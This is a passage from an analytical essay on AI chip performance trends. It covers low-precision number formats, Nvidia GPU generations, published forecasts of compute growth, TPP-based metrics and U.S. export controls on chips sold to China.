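Suppose Nvidia then doubled the speed of the other 84 percent with a two-bit format and doubled it again with a one-bit format. The overall speedup would rise to 4.3 and then 5.1, so the two halvings of precision would together speed up inference by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4. Running the sensitive layers in FP8 would raise that factor to 1.9. The calculation assumes that 16 percent of the layers account for 16 percent of the work. It also assumes, generously, that a two-bit model would need no more layers in long formats than a four-bit one does.

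### Models released in four bits

Several developers now publish models with weights already in four bits, so buyers don't have to round them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking in INT4 in November 2025. According to *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company used quantization-aware training, in which the last phase of training is done with rounded weights. This roughly doubled text generation speed, and all the benchmark scores Moonshot published are for the INT4 version. Artificial Analysis (2025) puts the model's 1 trillion weights at about 594 gigabytes, or 4.75 bits each, compared with just over a terabyte for the earlier FP8 release.

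DeepSeek followed with its V4 models in April 2026. It lists the expert weights, which make up most of a mixture-of-experts model, as FP4 and most of the other weights as FP8. The base versions, released before the final phase of training, are in FP8. At 8 bits each, V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take up 1,600 gigabytes, more than the 1,536 gigabytes of memory in an eight-GPU B200 machine. In the mixed format the model fits, and dangkai4u, a technical blogger, notes that it runs on one such machine.

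Most of these savings come from memory. Moonshot rounded only the weights, so the numbers multiplied with them stay in a longer format and the chip may not use 4-bit arithmetic. Fetching weights limits the speed of text generation when serving a few users at a time, so an older GPU without FP4 circuits still gets much of the benefit.

### Below four bits

Researchers have trained models with even shorter weights. Some of these models use only the values −1, 0 and 1, which carry about 1.6 bits each, and *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* cites a method for training with one-bit weights and activations (the numbers that flow between layers). Multiplying by −1, 0 or 1 only requires flipping a sign or dropping the number, but the chip still has to add the results, and the adder is already the largest part of many 4-bit units.

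Results from runs of this length on small models are weak evidence about large ones. Agrusa and colleagues point out that a recipe closely related to theirs worked on small models without any layers in long formats, then failed at larger scale. In their experiments, the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. A two-bit method that works in a short test could also fail in a larger model or a longer run.

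Chipmakers haven't committed to halving precision again. Nvidia introduced FP4 with the B200 in 2024, and FP4 is still the lowest-precision format in the specifications of the B300 (2025) and Rubin (2026).

Nvidia's 2023 test chip gives an idea of how much efficiency is left to gain without going below four bits. It performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, compared with about 12 trillion for the B300 (13,500 trillion FP4 operations per second at a 1,100-watt limit) and about 15 trillion for Rubin, which has a 2,300-watt limit. The test chip is about eight times as efficient as the B300, a little short of the tenfold gain that Dally forecasts.

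The comparison favours the test chip, which has no main memory and no links to other chips. Dally gives its area as 0.153 square millimetres, about one five-thousandth of an H100. The 95.6 figure also comes from the chip's lowest voltage, with half the inputs equal to zero. At that voltage the clock presumably runs near the bottom of its range, at 152 million cycles per second, where the chip does only about 0.3 trillion operations per second. Running at 1.76 billion cycles per second would make it almost 12 times as fast but needs up to 2.3 times the voltage, and energy per operation grows roughly with the square of the voltage. A large chip could run this slowly only if it had far more arithmetic units, which would take up more silicon.

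### Five years at three growth rates

The growth rates from earlier comparisons of GPUs lead to very different five-year forecasts. Huang's law, at 138 percent a year, implies chips 76 times as fast. The FP16 trend of Del Sozzo and colleagues, at 62 percent, implies chips 11 times as fast, and Epoch AI's 36 percent implies 4.7 times as fast.

Much of the difference comes from changes between the P100 and the B200 that can't easily happen again. The table shows the growth that remains as these changes are removed one at a time, projected over five years.

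| What the next five years repeat | Growth per year | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from 2016 to 2024 | 138% | 76× |
| Everything except shorter numbers | 101% | 33× |
| Also without a new doubling from sparsity | 84% | 21× |
| Also without more dies per GPU | 69% | 14× |
| Also without a jump like the first tensor cores | 39% | 5× |

The last row, which uses the growth in FP16 speed per die from the V100 to the B200, comes close to Epoch AI's trend. Removing only the gains from lower precision cuts the forecast from 76-fold to 33-fold, which is still a faster rate than either fixed-precision trend. The other one-off gains matter just as much, although chipmakers could repeat some of them. For example, Nvidia could join four dies, with cost and power as the only limits.

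If precision keeps halving every four years, as it did from 2016 to 2024, the two remaining halvings would last until 2032. On that schedule, lower precision could keep contributing to Huang's law for the next five years, but not for long after that. The accuracy results also suggest that these two halvings will be worth less than the earlier ones.

Rubin, which arrived in 2026, is a first test of these forecasts. Two years of growth from the B200 should make a chip 5.7 times as fast at Huang's rate, 2.6 times at the MIT rate and 1.8 times at Epoch AI's. By Nvidia's preliminary figures, Rubin is 1.8 times as fast at FP16, matching Epoch AI's trend, and 3.9 times as fast at FP4 without sparsity, well above the MIT trend. Nvidia got the larger gain by devoting more of the chip to short formats, without making the numbers any shorter. That can continue for a while after bit widths stop falling,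 but at most until all of the chip's arithmetic circuits are devoted to FP4.

### Why the split matters

How fast chips will improve depends on which sources of past gains run out, and the two accounts differ on how much each source contributed. Speed rose 1,000-fold in the ten years from the K20X to the H100, or about 32-fold per five years at a steady rate. In Dally's split, process shrinkage accounts for 2.5-fold of the 1,000-fold gain, and shorter numbers and sparsity account for 32-fold. In the transistor-based split, density and clock speed account for 19.5-fold, and shorter numbers and sparsity account for 8-fold if speed doubles each time number length is halved. The table shows the predicted five-year gain under each account if a source stops contributing.

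| What stops | Dally's split | Transistor-based split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32× | 32× |
| Process shrinkage | 20× | 7× |
| Shorter numbers and sparsity | 6× | 11× |
| Both | 3.5× | 2.5× |

Dally's numbers imply that slower process shrinkage would reduce future speedups only a little and the end of precision cuts would reduce them a lot, whereas an estimate based on transistor counts makes slower shrinkage the bigger threat. The two accounts lead to roughly the same forecast only if shrinkage and precision cuts both stop, and that forecast is much lower than any of the published trends.

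The last row is probably too optimistic in both columns. Most of the remaining design gain came with the first tensor cores in 2017, and the forecast depends on designers continuing to find gains of that size. The rows are also calculated as if the sources of speedup were independent, although matrix instructions save far more energy on short numbers than on long ones.

### Three forecasts and their treatment of precision

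Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts FP32 speed on ordinary cores, so it leaves out gains from lower precision. It fits a model to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of their progress. The model then extends both trends until they reach physical limits. Transistors stop shrinking at around 0.7 to 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until they approach the dataset's minimum of about 600,000 transistors per core.

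In the median forecast, shrinkage ends in 2030 and core counts stop growing in 2033. Speed then levels off between 100 and 1,000 trillion operations per second. The model doesn't explicitly include heat limits. It also assumes that transistors keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years, although Epoch AI notes that the pace could slow as new ideas get harder to find and research spending grows more slowly. A 2022 industry roadmap quoted by Epoch AI forecast that the shrinking of chip dimensions would level off around 2028.

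Rubin has already reached the bottom of that range. Its ordinary cores are rated at 130 trillion FP32 operations per second, although Nvidia needed more than one die to get there. Its tensor cores do 2,000 trillion in TF32, twice the top of the range, and 35,000 trillion in FP4. The forecast may be right about FP32 and still miss most of the progress that matters for AI, because it excludes the tensor cores, which do the AI calculations.

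Transistors per ordinary core have also risen so far, from 2.6 million in the K20X to about 4.7 million in the H100, whereas the model's second stage predicts a fall. Nvidia is using its transistors for tensor cores and has no reason to strip its ordinary cores down to the leanest historical design. The gains the model predicts after 2030 may therefore come from other parts of the chip.

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that the world's total stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.65 from making more chips and a factor of 1.35 from making better ones. The 1.35 extends Epoch AI's historical trend. Dean measures chip improvement as TPP (speed multiplied by bit width) per unit of die area, so that a bigger chip doesn't count as a better one.

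He checked the rate against Nvidia's plans. In April 2025 he expected Rubin to reach 6,000 trillion FP16 operations per second, six times the H100's speed. He attributed the last step, from the B200 to Rubin, to a 1.2-fold larger die, a 1.7-fold gain from the move to a 3 nm process, and a 1.1-fold gain from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the new process accounts for 66 percent of the combined gain, compared with 13 percent in Dally's account of past gains. Dividing the six-fold gain over the H100 by the 2.4-fold increase in die size leaves a 2.5-fold gain in three years, or 1.35-fold a year.

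Rubin's preliminary specifications list only 4,000 trillion operations per second at FP16. Its TPP equals that of four H100s at FP16 and almost nine at FP4, while Dean forecast six. If Rubin's die is as large as he assumed, its efficiency per unit of area grew 19 percent a year measured at FP16 and 54 percent measured at FP4. His 35 percent is a reasonable middle, but the gap between the two measures is larger than any uncertainty he discusses about the manufacturing process. Combined with his 1.65-fold annual growth in production, the lower rate gives about 7.5 times as much new computing power after three years, and the higher rate gives about 17 times as much.

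TPP also leaves out speedups from lower precision. If the next generation of chips ran 2-bit models twice as fast as 4-bit ones, its TPP would be the same in both formats and Dean's forecast wouldn't change, but users would get twice as many tokens. The end of precision cuts therefore won't affect a forecast in TPP, but the forecast will understate what chips can do as long as models keep moving to shorter numbers.

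Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance also uses TPP, dividing the total TPP of the AI chips sold each quarter by the amount spent on them in constant dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, price-performance grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Five years of growth at 49 percent would give a 7-fold gain, and the ends of the interval would give 4.7-fold and almost 13-fold.

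That smooth rate combines two different periods. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, while customers were still buying the H100, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced the H100. A trend fitted to 12 quarters with one change of chip generation can't show how often such changes will happen.

Epoch AI appears to rate the GB300 at its FP4 speed, which gives it 50 percent more TPP than its FP8 speed would. The GB300 therefore provides 32 percent more TPP per dollar than the GB200 for buyers whose models run in four bits, but about 12 percent less at FP8, because it costs more and is no faster. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in the dataset. Rating it at FP8 would cut that quarter's average TPP per dollar by about 18 percent and lower the growth between the first and last quarters from 40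 to 31 percent a year.

### If transistors shrink more slowly

An end to process shrinkage is the best-studied way progress could slow, but it needn't be sudden. Each new process since 2016 has cost more and delivered less than its name suggests, and the 1.7-fold gain Dean expected from the 3 nm process is already below the doubling expected under Moore's law.

Chipmakers can make up for some of the loss by joining more dies, stacking memory on top of logic and moving power wires underneath the transistors. Epoch AI's model leaves out 3D designs, so the plateau it predicts applies only to flat chips. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, which considers 3D stacking, transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. That would last more than a decade at the pace of 2012 to 2022, when density rose 7.8-fold.

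However, a GPU with four dies uses twice as much power as one with two, and twice as much of the silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut chips. Dean expects the supply of advanced wafers to hold back production after 2027, and yearly growth in chip output to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. If designers respond to slower shrinkage with bigger packages, each chip gets faster but fewer are made. A forecast of speed per chip would not show the slower growth in total computing power.

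Lower-precision numbers help most in this situation because they allow more computation with the same transistors and power. Their main limitation as a replacement for shrinkage is that precision can be halved only twice more.

### Designers kept on older nodes

Export controls create a real version of that thought experiment. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China, and Chinese companies make their own chips on older processes than Nvidia uses. Dean estimates that China's domestic chips are about three years behind Nvidia's in quality.

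How much speedup a designer loses by staying on an older process depends on how much of the gain is credited to process shrinkage. By Dally's account, a designer stuck on the K20X's 28 nm process from 2012 to 2022 would have lost a factor of 2.5, but could still have reached a 400-fold speedup instead of 1,000-fold. By transistor count, the loss is a factor of 19.5, which leaves a 51-fold speedup. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's power formula, which accounts for the electricity that extra transistors use, suggests a loss of roughly a factor of 5.

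The transistor count gives a better estimate of advertised speed, because a 28 nm chip has no room for the H100's arithmetic units. A more realistic example is a designer limited to 7 nm, the process Nvidia used for the A100. An H100 design scaled down to the A100's 54 billion transistors and run at the A100's clock speed would do about 1,030 trillion FP8 operations per second. The real A100 does 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, and the H100 does 1,979 trillion. Copying the design would recover 44 percent of the gain from the A100 to the H100, measured on a logarithmic scale.

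U.S. export controls on chips use total processing performance (TPP). The first rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had slower links. In 2023 the government dropped the condition about links and added limits on TPP per unit of die area. The best chip Nvidia could then sell to China was the H20. In December 2025 the government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200, in return for a 25 percent share of the sales.

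Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the gap in TPP between the best chip available in the United States, the B300, and the best exportable one was 23.6-fold under the stricter rules and fell to 3.54-fold with the H200. The rules take each chip's highest TPP in any format, so the B300 counts at FP4. Measured in other ways, the second gap changes a good deal:

| B300 against H200 | Gap |
|---|---|
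| TPP at FP8 for both | 2.3× |
| Highest TPP of each chip | 3.5× |
| Operations per second on a 4-bit model | 7× |

The last row is larger because the H200 has no FP4 units and has to run 4-bit numbers at its FP8 speed. If Chinese companies use mostly 8-bit models, the H200 puts them close behind. If most useful models move to 4-bit arithmetic, they are much further behind than the official measure suggests. The gap would be smaller for text generation limited by memory speed. The TPP limits don't cover memory, but US rules now also consider a chip's total memory bandwidth.

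Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking shows that a company without the newest chips can still get much of the benefit of 4-bit weights. *INT4 vs FP4*, a post on the Hugging Face model-sharing site, argues that Moonshot chose INT4 for the model because export controls had left it and its customers without Blackwell GPUs. The A800, which Chinese companies could buy until 2023, runs INT4 directly. Artificial Analysis also says older GPUs' lack of FP4 may be a reason. Moonshot says it moved to four bits for speed and memory use, so the link to export controls is a plausible guess.

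China may be limited more by how many AI chips it can make than by their quality. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip. But they cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. They also doubt that export controls keep rivals behind for long, noting that Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery failed to stop the United States and continental Europe from building their own industries. Precision cuts and better designs spread even more easily than machines, since researchers publish most of them.

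### Designs that could break the trend

All of these forecasts extend the history of GPUs, and a different kind of chip could improve faster or slower than that trend. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. They think that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it, and that the largest gains will come from putting arithmetic and memory together. Their proposals include stacking the two in dense layers and doing calculations inside the memory. A 1,000-fold gain in ten years means doubling every year, which is about how fast advertised GPU speed grew from 2012 to 2022, while efficiency rose only about 340-fold.

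Chen and colleagues propose a goal and a research agenda, but don't claim that current trends will reach the goal. They also count gains from better models, as does Dally, who combines a tenfold gain from hardware with a further 10- to 100-fold from efficient, specialised models. His figures multiply to 100- to 1,000-fold, so the goal is at the top of his range.

Groq already sells unusual processors that keep a model's weights in on-chip memory and have no separate main memory. They can read about 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times as much as the B200 reads from its main memory. Comparing chips by peak operations per second would miss this advantage, and comparing them by main-memory bandwidth would give Groq's chip a score of zero. Its on-chip memory is small, so a large model has to be spread over many chips, and the links between them then limit speed.

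This weakens any forecast based on a single trend line. A more accurate method would forecast each type of chip separately, starting from whatever limits its speed, such as memory bandwidth for GPUs or memory capacity for Groq's design. That requires knowing when engineers will remove each limit, which is harder than extending a line through past speeds. GPUs will probably still run most inference for the next few years, so a single trend line may not be far off.

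Past forecasts would have missed the largest change in GPU design. From the K20X in 2012 to the P100 in 2016, Nvidia's best speed rose 5.4-fold, or 52 percent a year, a gain that includes the switch from FP32 to FP16. Extending that trend to 2022 would have predicted about 265 trillion operations per second. The H100 reached 989 trillion at FP16, nearly four times as much, and most of the difference came from tensor cores, which first appeared a year after the P100.
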